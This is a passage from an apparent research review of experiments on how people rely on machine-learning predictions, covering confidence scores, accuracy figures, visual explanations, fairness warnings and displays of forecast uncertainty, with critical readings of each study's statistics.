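| Measure | Confidence scores | Stated accuracy | Accuracy in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement rate | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
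| Switch rate | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people rate predictions as more likely to be right, but didn't make them follow those predictions more. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants anchored on the score, since they had just read it and stated their own belief on the same scale from 0 to 1. When the stated accuracy was high, participants switched to the model's predictions more and reported more trust only if the model had also done well in the first half of the experiment.

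The scores gave participants little to act on, which may explain why they appeared to neglect confidence. Each person saw scores from a narrow range, which made it hard to pick out the doubtful predictions. In half the groups, the scores also clashed with the results. For example, one model with scores above 0.8 was right 55% of the time. For three of the four models behind the experiment, the scores correlated only weakly with whether a prediction was right (0.18 to 0.28), so someone who ignored them lost little.

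### Judging a model by agreement

Users of a readmission model may wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right, and some never find out. People then need another way to judge the model, and an obvious one is to check whether it agrees with them when they feel sure.

Suppose a nurse is confident about 20 patients but is right about only 14 of them. She compares two models.

| Nurse's answer | Patients | Model A agrees | Model A is right | Model B agrees | Model B is right |
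|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 14 |

Because she feels sure, she treats her own answers as the truth. Model A matches all 20 of them and model B matches 8, so she concludes that A is 100% accurate and B 40%. Both are actually 70% accurate. She then follows A on harder patients, where she has no firm opinion, although the comparison contained no evidence about them.

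Her method also leads her to prefer the model that can help her least. Model A makes the same six mistakes she does, while B is right about all six of those patients. B is also wrong about six patients she got right, so if she always switched to its answer, she would still have 14 correct. But B's disagreements with her could help her find cases worth checking.

Agreement is a better guide when confident people are nearly always right. For yes-or-no predictions, if the model's errors are unrelated to the user's, the expected rate of agreement is

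*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

where *h* is the user's accuracy and *m* is the model's. A user who is always right will agree with a 70% accurate model 70% of the time, and one who is right 95% of the time will agree with it 68% of the time. For the nurse, who is right 70% of the time, the expected agreement is 58%. Shared errors push the rate up, as with model A. A model trained on nurses' past judgements could easily have this problem.

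Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same numbers in an experiment with 301 online workers. They first ran a pilot with 315 people to find speed-dating encounters that most people judged confidently, and chose 20 of these so that the majority was right on 14. Three models, each also right on 14, agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the encounters. Participants received no feedback. They then judged ten encounters that people in the pilot had found hard, on which all three models made the same predictions.

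Participants relied significantly more on the model that had agreed with them most than on the one that had agreed least (*d* = 0.49 for switching). They also considered it more accurate and competent. They relied on it more both when its predictions were right and when they were wrong.

A second experiment, with 466 people, added a screen showing the model's accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 encounters. Accuracy now had a significant effect on reliance, while earlier agreement lost most of its influence and no longer had a significant effect. Participants had evidently been using agreement as a substitute for the accuracy figure.

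In a third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance only among people who had also been confident when they agreed, not among those who had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel a task is beyond them could miss a warning in this way. The evidence is weaker than in the other two experiments because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to exclude 94 participants to make them comparable.

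### Why better-aligned reliance may not improve decisions

Confidence scores can lead people to rely on a model more in the cases where it is more reliable, without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 US census dataset, also used by Kaur and colleagues, earned more than $50,000. Half the participants saw confidence scores, shown as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated and spread evenly from 50% to 100% across the 40 cases.

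Participants who saw the scores followed the model much more when its confidence was above 80% and seemed to follow it slightly less when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see the scores relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels. The pattern held even when participants had to hand over a decision to the model without seeing its prediction. However, showing the scores did not make final answers more accurate.

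The likely reason is that the model was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence. Overall, it was right 75% of the time, while participants working alone were right 65% of the time. An ideal user who knew only this would always follow the model, whatever the score, so the scores had almost no value for the decision. They could have helped only people who also knew which of their own answers were unusually reliable. Participants did follow the model more when its confidence was high, but in those cases they and the model rarely disagreed in the first place.

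Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them the person's marital status, which the model lacked. That made no clear difference, but leaving out marital status had reduced the model's accuracy by only one percentage point. A fairer test would need users who know something important that the model does not, like the nurse in the earlier example, who was more accurate than the model on its low-confidence cases.

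Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that confidence affected behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' study because participants had no other indicator of performance. But those participants learned the model's accuracy after the practice round and found out after every case whether the model had been right. Confidence more likely affected their behaviour because they saw scores from 50% to 100% in one session and could compare them.

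Another nine participants saw a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, instead of a score. Their reliance didn't vary with the model's confidence, and their decisions were no better. Groups of nine are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

#### Adding error rates and explanations

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) assigned 112 online workers to four groups. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw its confidence score, a third also saw an error rate for each type of prediction, and the last also saw charts explaining the model. Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. The researchers updated the income threshold to $100,000 and chose cases on which the model was 75% accurate.

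All three groups that saw confidence scores finished significantly above 75%, and the group that saw only predictions did not. But the two groups with the most information were already doing better before they received any help, and neither improved significantly. Participants gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, the group with explanations got slightly worse.

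Explanations helped people understand the model but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes. In a final quiz, 64.3% of the people who had seen explanations could name the attribute that most influenced a particular prediction, compared with nobody in the other groups.

The screen showed the model's accuracy as 91% for predictions of an income below $100,000 and 59% for predictions of one above. These rates seemed to strongly affect whether participants switched, though the researchers had too few disagreements to test this. The table covers cases in which the participant was unsure and the model was confident.

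| Model's prediction | Switch rate with confidence score | Switch rate with score and error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100,000 | 60% | 89% |
| Above $100,000 | 57% | 41% |

Participants apparently read the error rates and acted on them, but the on-screen description of those rates was probably wrong. Papantonis and Belle describe the two figures as recall, the share of people in each income group whom the model identifies correctly, while the wording on the screen describes precision, the share of each kind of prediction that is correct. Half the cases in the experiment were above the income threshold. With 100 people on each side, a model with those recall rates would label 132 people as below the threshold and be right about 91 of them, or 69%. It would label 68 people as above it and be right about 59, or 87%. If these rates held for the cases in the experiment, participants became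 more willing to follow predictions of income below the threshold, which were less reliable, and less willing to follow predictions of income above it.

#### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments also find that confidence information has a clearer effect on which predictions people follow than on their results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 24.6% of the time when working alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with one of four kinds of AI support, which did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw the model's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who read explanations written by a language model. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions (75.8% compared with 84.2%), which helps explain why their overall accuracy was no better.

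*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with people without this help, they did much better on the questions the model got right and no better on those it got wrong. They could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but they still usually accepted the model's mistakes on these questions, where a second opinion was most needed.

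### Which kind of neglect each experiment can detect

In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, and by Rechkemmer and Yin, changing the stated accuracy changed participants' behaviour, which shows that many people notice the number. Lu and Yin's second experiment shows the same for accuracy on a feedback screen, and Zhang and colleagues' first experiment shows it for confidence scores. All of these displays were simple, and the figures were hard to miss. Someone using a crowded dashboard might overlook a number that these participants saw beside every prediction.

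Misunderstanding is harder to detect from behaviour. In the first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised belief in individual predictions by only 2.7 percentage points among people whose model was right 55% of the time. They may have misunderstood the figure, disbelieved it, or preferred the confidence score next to it. Showing participants only the stated accuracy and asking how many of the next 20 predictions they expected to be right would help separate these explanations. Suh and colleagues' interviews are more direct evidence of misunderstanding, since the domain experts said they couldn't interpret the metrics.

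None of these experiments can show the effect of a missing baseline, because none compared people who saw the score of a trivial rule with people who didn't. Yin and colleagues' feedback screen let participants compare the model with themselves, which is useful but is not a comparison with a trivial rule. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has a more suitable design, in which lay users choose between a common cold, influenza and dengue before and after receiving a model's advice. The researchers count how often people choose each disease and ask them to estimate the model's precision, so the study can test whether people consider how common each disease is. An experiment with a discriminatory bar-exam model is also relevant to missing baselines.

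A study can show that people give accuracy figures too little weight relative to vivid examples only if it makes the two conflict and establishes how much weight each deserves. Yin and colleagues came closest, by making a model's accuracy on 20 predictions conflict with its accuracy on a larger dataset. But participants saw the result for those 20 predictions as a percentage and never learned which ones were wrong, so they hardly had a vivid example to weigh.

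*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests which examples people find important. In three experiments, participants rated an AI system that looks for people and explained their ratings. They mentioned correct detections in 62.5% to 75.8% of cases and misses in 30.4% to 62.7%, but correct rejections, where the system rightly reported nobody, in only 2.5% to 10.4%. Accuracy gives correct rejections the same weight as correct detections, so the ratings were probably closer to recall. That may be a reasonable way to judge a system meant to stop trains from hitting people, but a researcher who compared the ratings only with accuracy could wrongly conclude that participants had overlooked the system's statistical performance.

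## Experiments on charts and explanations that raise trust without informing

Accuracy figures and confidence scores at least measure something about a model. A tool can also display a university's logo, the size of the training data or a panel of charts explaining each prediction, any of which might make a user trust the model more. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024) call a visualization "trust junk" if it raises trust but has no meaningful connection with the model or its data. They adapted the phrase from "chart junk", an older term for decoration that makes the data harder to read.

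They collected 65 papers, mostly from conferences held between 2019 and 2022, and kept 40 that claimed, based on their own findings, that some aspect of a visualization affected trust. They condensed these claims into nine and sorted them into three groups, which they compare to knobs that a designer can turn up too far:

- **Model and explanation:** high accuracy, explanations of how the model works, displays of uncertainty, and provenance (where the data, the model or a result came from).
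- **Visual form:** charts that show more of the detail in the data, additional views of the data, and attractive, easy-to-use design.
- **Social engineering:** interactive controls, and social cues such as a human-like assistant or a colleague's recommendation.

Most of these features can help users judge a model. For example, interactive controls let a user test how a prediction changes with age, but a button that does nothing, like those at some pedestrian crossings, gives only a feeling of control. Wall and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content raised trust as much as real ones. Wall and colleagues' own framework organizes other people's findings, some of which conflict, and they had not yet tested it.

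### A bar-exam model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether correct information could have the same effect. They used records of 20,000 people who took the American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It does not use grades, class rank or any other information in the records.

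The model is 93.7% accurate, but a rule predicting that everyone passes would be 94.8% accurate. Their predictions differ only for Black men, all of whom the model predicts will fail. Since the model is less accurate than the rule, most of its predictions of failure were wrong. If both figures cover all 20,000 people, the 1.1-point gap means that about 220 more Black men passed than failed.

Correll and colleagues randomly assigned 83 online participants to one of three displays. All three showed a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw only this, and another also saw accuracy statistics, but not the 94.8% baseline. The last group saw all of that plus histograms of the candidate's scores and profiles of the three most similar candidates. These profiles gave the candidates' actual exam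 results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass, then rated the model.

| | Origin only | Origin and accuracy | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Average trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreement that the model is fair across races (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

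Participants who saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also accepted more of the model's errors (89.3%, compared with 75.3%) and were more satisfied with the explanation. Their trust scores were significantly higher than those of the group that saw only the model's origin. Scores for the group that also saw accuracy statistics fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

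The higher agreement is harder to interpret than the higher trust. Grades and test scores do not show how this model works, but they do help predict who will pass the bar. The histograms may therefore have changed participants' own forecasts as well as their opinion of the model. A change in their forecasts would not explain why they trusted the model more.

Ratings of racial fairness differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.035), but the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for asking four questions. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw only the model's origin mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three participants, one in each group, partly identified what the model was using, and none identified it fully.

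With fewer than 30 people per group, these results are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 12 in 28 runs from about 27% to 61%. The experiment also used just one model, which was deliberately crude. It added the histograms and similar candidates at the same time, so it can't show which of them raised trust or whether the amount of information mattered more than its content. No group saw the 94.8% baseline, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing it would have made people more sceptical.

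The experiment still broadens the idea of trust junk. The accuracy figure was true and described the model, but it reassured people because they had no baseline to compare it with and because overall accuracy doesn't measure whether a model is fair. Whether a chart is trust junk therefore depends partly on what the user needs to judge.

### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

More explanation does not always increase trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, about a model that recommended whether to approve a loan. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It favoured men, recommending approval for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

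For the main comparison, 438 participants each saw seven predictions explained by one of six charts from five software tools. One of the seven examples showed, side by side, a man and a woman whose details differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan. Participants answered questions about what the model had predicted and why, whether it was biased, and how much they trusted it.

| Chart | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
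|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each variable's effect, with the predicted probabilities | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows that add up each variable's effect | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same effects in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of effects | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | How the prediction would change if one variable changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
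| Anchors | Rules under which the prediction stays the same | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was only −0.28. Since the model discriminated against women, lower trust was an improvement. The comprehension questions put some charts at a disadvantage because they were about which variable mattered most, which ceteris-paribus profiles don't show directly.

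Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between comprehension and trust ran through perceived bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias. Among people with equal comprehension, each additional point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect, through perceived bias, of about −0.63. The remaining direct effect was 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. Someone who scored 10 points higher on comprehension would be expected to score about 6 points lower on trust, almost entirely because they saw more bias.

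The calculation assumes that perceived bias affects trust and not the reverse, but someone who already distrusted automated lending might have been quicker to call the model unfair. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, in which they changed either the chart or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
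|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a chart with extra plots instead of a simpler one, with the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The fairer model approved similar shares of men and women and of older and younger people, though it was slightly less accurate (79.0% instead of 81.4%). People trusted it more, which suggests that a clear chart can help them tell a better model from a worse one. But the extra plots also raised trust, even though the model was as biased as before. This resembles the effect of the crowded display in the bar-exam experiment.

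The smaller effects are less certain than they appear. Each survey had about 75 participants, and by a rough calculation, a difference of 0.20 or more between groups of that size would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three effects on trust. The most likely explanation is that their tests counted each person's answers to the seven predictions separately, which would overstate the certainty. By the same calculation, the gain in comprehension from explicit values and the extra trust in the fairer model are unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect of the extra plots needs to be replicated.

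Perceived bias is an imperfect measure of whether people detected the model's fault. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory because its listed inputs included sex and age. People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to approve them or rightly refuse them (*d* = 1.26). No change to the charts affected trust nearly as much.

### Bar charts, text and warning labels

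People may prefer a model for other reasons even when they can see that it is unfair. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), participants chose between two investment models. One gave men and women the same return (for example, 50%), while the other had a higher average return but favoured one gender (say, 40% for men and 80% for women).

In the first experiment, 1,326 people each made 48 such choices, for themselves or for a client. They chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw them in bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to subtract one return from another, while a bar chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants' explanations fit this account. Those who compared the returns for men and women chose the fair model more often than those who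 looked for the highest return for their own gender.

A follow-up with 410 people did not reproduce the advantage of text. Across eight wordings and four styles of bar chart, participants chose the fair model 41.0% of the time with text and 42.7% with bars. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the follow-up used only two sizes of bias and the first covered a wide range. That may be right, but it also means that designers can't rely on text to make people choose the fairer model. The small reversal may be due to chance. Its significance test treated percentages from repeated resampling of the same participants as new observations, so it doesn't show whether the result would recur.

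Warning labels had a larger effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts with or without the words "This robot is unfair to a specific gender".

| Warning | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased model | 54.2% |
| On the fair model | 25.4% |

The bars showed which model was fair, so people could have checked the label against them. Yet a false warning influenced people almost as much as a true one. If the readmission model in a hospital tool were labelled "tested for bias", users might also accept the label without checking it, though Gaba and colleagues tested only negative labels.

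Their measure of trust also reflected other motives. Participants investing for themselves could reasonably expect more money from a model biased in their favour, and only 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair model in that situation. Preferring the biased model is therefore not evidence of overtrust. The choices also had no real financial consequences, so people might have behaved differently with their own money. However, the changes caused by the labels do show that a few words can influence people more than the data in a chart.

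### Examples that users can check for themselves

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested a display that made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Thirty-three employees of an American national laboratory decided whether to accept a model's identification of a leaf as one of ten species. The model was 71% accurate. The display explained each prediction by showing similar leaves from the training data, some of the predicted species and some of others, so participants could compare them with the new leaf.

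Yang and colleagues separately counted how often participants correctly followed or rejected the model's recommendation, how often they followed a wrong one, and how often they rejected a right one. Compared with no explanation, all the explanations led participants to make more correct decisions (*d* = 0.84 in one comparison) and follow fewer wrong recommendations (*d* = −1.01). With the best displays, participants made almost no mistakes. A participant who always accepted the model's answer would have been correct in only 20 of the 27 main trials in each condition.

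People made many more correct decisions when explanations showed photographs of the leaves than when they showed rose charts, which are circular charts with a petal for each measurement (*d* = 1.90). The rose charts accurately represented the measurements the model used, but an accurate display doesn't necessarily help people judge a model's predictions. A rose chart gave them 14 unlabelled measurements, whereas in a photograph they could recognise a similar leaf, including details the model had never received.

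Participants did not always prefer the layout that helped them most. Most preferred to see the examples in a simple grid. The grid, a tree and a network diagram worked about equally well for photographs. For rose charts, participants made better decisions with the tree, even though they rated the grid as easier to understand.

Part of the benefit may have come from having reference leaves to look at. The comparison display had no examples, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of explaining the model. Participants also learned after every trial whether the model had been right, which a nurse using a readmission model would not. Comparing patients is harder than comparing leaves, because two patients with similar records can have different outcomes for reasons that neither record shows.

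#### Explanations that point to the wrong place

Explanations could also help by revealing that a model is using the wrong evidence. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Their 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs, usually with a prediction from a model. Everyone who saw predictions got them from the same model, but the maps differed:

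- Genuine maps came from that model and mostly highlighted the face.
- Spurious maps came from another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness had been tied to age, and often highlighted the background.
- Random maps highlighted patches near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with any model.

| Display | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
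| Prediction with genuine map | 8.0 |
| Prediction with spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction with random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions helped participants, but the maps did not significantly change their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, participants rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed the faults and accepted the predictions anyway. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but that the ages it predicted sounded mostly right.

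This mistake did little harm because the predictions were equally good in every group, so a participant who ignored a random map and kept using the model did well. The experiment shows that a faulty map is a weak warning, but it doesn't show that such a map would lead people to follow a bad model. The results are also consistent with a moderate effect, since the interval for the random maps included an increase of almost 1.5 years in the distance between people's guesses and the model's predictions.

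Another group saw no maps, but the display called the model "Pat", showed a picture of a robot, and reminded people that Pat wasn't perfect. Their average error was also 8.0 years, as good as that of the people who saw genuine maps, even though Pat's name and picture contained no information about how the model worked.

#### What people infer from missing information

A clear explanation can mislead people about what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that the explanation gave enough information to judge and one that it did not.

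One explanation was a bar chart ranking measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) by their importance to the model. It did not show whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk. Another explanation mapped how one person's prediction would change as two of the measurements varied. The others were a sentence describing a change that would have produced a different prediction, and the model's equation or decision tree.

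| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Importance ranking | 68% |
| Sentence about a different outcome | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on questions about information the explanations left out. Readers of the sentence about a different outcome did best, but only 39% of them recognised that they couldn't judge the statement. Xuan and colleagues' regression results imply about 20% for the importance ranking and 24% for the map, the two easiest explanations to understand. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so most people were drawing conclusions that these charts did not support. Some may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up, but people who answered these questions wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

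This complicates Kaufman and colleagues' finding that better comprehension helps people see a model's faults, because that study's comprehension questions covered only what the charts showed. A nurse could correctly read from a chart that age is the most important variable in a readmission model, then wrongly conclude that the model predicts a high risk for every older patient. Xuan and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance, so it is still unknown whether such misreadings lead people to follow wrong predictions.

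### Which features inform and which only reassure

A feature informs users if it helps them treat good predictions or models differently from bad ones, and only reassures them if it raises trust in both. By this test, some explanations do little but persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it would correct their mistake and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For people with AI experience who saw bar charts, the rates were 53.0% and 59.0%, so they followed bad advice slightly more often than good advice.

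Explanations that include evidence against the prediction look more promising. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. When explanations argued both for and against the answer, people called them helpful in 72.4% of responses. In those responses, people were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong answers than with any other kind of explanation. This comparison leaves out the responses in which people found the explanation unhelpful, so it may overstate the benefit of arguing both sides.

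Yang and colleagues' photographs most clearly informed people, because they reduced both kinds of mistake. They also included similar leaves from other species, which gave people evidence for and against a prediction. Showing explicit values for each variable's effect can inform people when the model wrongly uses a variable they recognise as inappropriate, such as sex in a loan decision. A warning label informs people only if it is true, and they seem poor at checking whether it is. The saliency maps in the age experiment did not inform people or clearly reassure them.

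The developer's reputation, an accuracy figure without a baseline, and histograms of variables the model doesn't use are reassuring, but they don't help people judge whether the bar-exam model is fair. A small table of predicted pass rates by race and sex would have been far more useful, because it would have shown 0% for Black men and 100% for everyone else. None of the three groups saw such a table.

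## Experiments on showing uncertainty and prediction distributions

A forecast of a quantity needs a fuller display than a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a hospital's model forecasts 62 free beds for Monday, and the bed manager must cancel operations if there will be fewer than 50. She can't tell from the number 62 alone how likely a shortage is. If the predictive distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 8, the probability is 6.7%.

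### Four ways to draw a forecast

| Display | What the manager sees | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | A line from 46 to 78, which should contain the actual number 95% of the time | The ends are limits, or every value between them is equally likely |
| Violin plot | A symmetrical shape, widest at 62, whose width shows how probable nearby values are | The width at 50 is the chance of having fewer than 50 beds |
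| Quantile dotplot | Twenty dots, each worth 5% of the probability | Each dot is a real Monday from the past, or a value without a dot is impossible |
| Ordinal symbol | A row of question marks, with more of them in gold when uncertainty is higher | Two gold marks out of five mean a 40% chance of error, or more gold is better, as in a star rating |

*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which even researchers misinterpreted intervals. The designer's choice of interval also matters. An 80% interval for the same forecast runs from 52 to 72, and a manager who took its ends as limits would conclude that a shortage couldn't happen.

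A violin plot contains the information needed to estimate the chance of a shortage, but a reader would have to compare the area below 50 with the whole area, which is hard to do by eye. Question marks are much quicker to read but don't show that chance.

A quantile dotplot lets her count dots instead. The software divides the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability and puts a dot at the median of each, so the lowest dot has 2.5% of the probability below it, the next has 7.5%, and so on up to 97.5%. For the normal forecast, the lowest dot is at 62 − 1.96 × 8 = 46.3 and the next is at 50.5. One of the 20 dots falls below 50, so the manager reads the chance as 5%, close to the exact figure.

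Now suppose a neighbouring hospital has a 50% chance of closing its emergency department over the weekend. The model predicts 45 free beds if the department closes and 79 if it stays open. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 3. The mean is still 62. Here are the two dotplots, turned on their sides, with the dots grouped into columns five beds wide.

| Free beds | Normal forecast | Forecast with two peaks |
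|---|---|---|
| 40–45 | | ●●●●● |
| 45–50 | ● | ●●●●● |
| 50–55 | ●●● | |
| 55–60 | ●●●● | |
| 60–65 | ●●●●● | |
| 65–70 | ●●●● | |
| 70–75 | ●● | ● |
| 75–80 | ● | ●●●●● |
| 80–85 | | ●●●● |

Ten dots now fall below 50, and the exact chance of a shortage is 47.6%. A tool that displayed only the mean would show "62" for both forecasts, although 62 free beds is almost impossible in the second. A conventional interval would hardly help. The second distribution has a standard deviation of 17.3, so an interval that assumed a normal shape would run from 28 to 96, and 62, in the middle, would look like the best guess.

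Zhao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reasoned better from quantile dotplots than from other displays. Dotplots also performed better in the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, although the ideal-user analysis later showed that its participants had little to gain from any chart.

### Admissions forecasts with violin plots and question marks

Zhao and colleagues asked online workers to act as graduate admissions officers. Participants saw an applicant's grades, test scores, recommendation rating and research experience, and forecast, on a scale from 0 to 100, how the applicant's chance of admission ranked among all applicants. A linear regression made the same forecast, with a typical error of about 12 points. Participants could accept its number or enter their own, and they earned a bonus of up to a dollar if their errors were small.

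Each participant judged six applicants five times, using a different display each time: a table, histograms, the model's forecast alone, the forecast with a violin plot around it, and the forecast with question marks beside it. The model's uncertainty was low for three applicants and high for the other three, who were edge cases, such as people with low grades but high test scores. Beforehand, participants saw ten forecasts with the actual results and passed a quiz on which displays showed more uncertainty. Fifty people took part in the main experiment and 27 in a repeat with different applicants.

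| Share of forecasts accepted | Forecast alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, main experiment | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty, repeat | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty, main experiment | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High uncertainty, repeat | 38% | 44% | 30% |

When uncertainty was low, the two displays together raised the odds of accepting a forecast by a factor of 1.56 in the main experiment (95% interval 1.11 to 2.20) and 1.85 in the repeat (1.17 to 2.92). When uncertainty was high, they had no significant effect.

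This is probably because low uncertainty is a good reason to accept a forecast, whereas high uncertainty justifies rejecting it only if the participant has a better estimate, and the unusual applicants were hard for people to predict too. Zhao and colleagues treat rejection as the right response to high uncertainty, but their error figures make this doubtful. Even for the high-uncertainty applicants, participants' errors were about 5 points smaller when they could see the model's forecast than when they saw only the applicant's details. The forecast clearly helped, though some participants may have used it to adjust their own estimates instead of accepting it.

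Participants also seem to have judged most forecasts by plausibility. About half of their explanations for accepting a forecast were that they agreed with it or found it reasonable, and 63% of their explanations for rejecting one were that it was not good enough or unrealistic. Only 12% of explanations for accepting and 13% for rejecting mentioned the model's uncertainty. These two percentages appear to include trials that didn't display uncertainty, and excluding those trials would raise both to around a fifth or somewhat less. A few people even gave high uncertainty as their reason for accepting a forecast.

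Each experiment also had only three edge cases. With the forecast alone, acceptance for high-uncertainty applicants was 58% in the main experiment and 38% in the repeat. That difference is bigger than the one either display made, so the particular applicants probably affected acceptance more than the chart did.

Participants matched their acceptance of forecasts to the uncertainty somewhat better with question marks than with the violin plot, but the difference was significant only for low uncertainty in the main experiment and only for high uncertainty in the repeat. Counting symbols is easier than comparing the spread of two curves, and participants cited uncertainty as a reason more often when they saw question marks. Yet they rated the model as more trustworthy with the violin plot. On items such as reliability and dependability, the violin plot at least doubled the odds of a higher rating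 compared with the forecast alone. A designer who tested the two displays with a questionnaire would probably have chosen the violin plot, even though it was less effective at matching acceptance to uncertainty.

Both displays also made participants more confident in their final answers, roughly tripling the odds of a higher rating, but did not make the answers significantly more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), by contrast, showing experts the uncertainty of a forecast significantly lowered their confidence in their decisions, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore it. Mason and colleagues pointed out that lower confidence can be the right response to uncertain data.

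### Calibrating people or persuading them

A display that calibrates trust should make people follow a narrow distribution more closely than a wide one. A display that merely persuades should make them follow the forecast more closely whatever the distribution looks like. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, ran an experiment that could in principle tell these apart. They asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from their floor area and number of bedrooms. After each estimate, participants saw a model's forecast and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five displays:

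- the forecast alone;
- a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $80;
- a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $250;
- a skewed distribution with the same $250 standard deviation and a long tail of higher rents;
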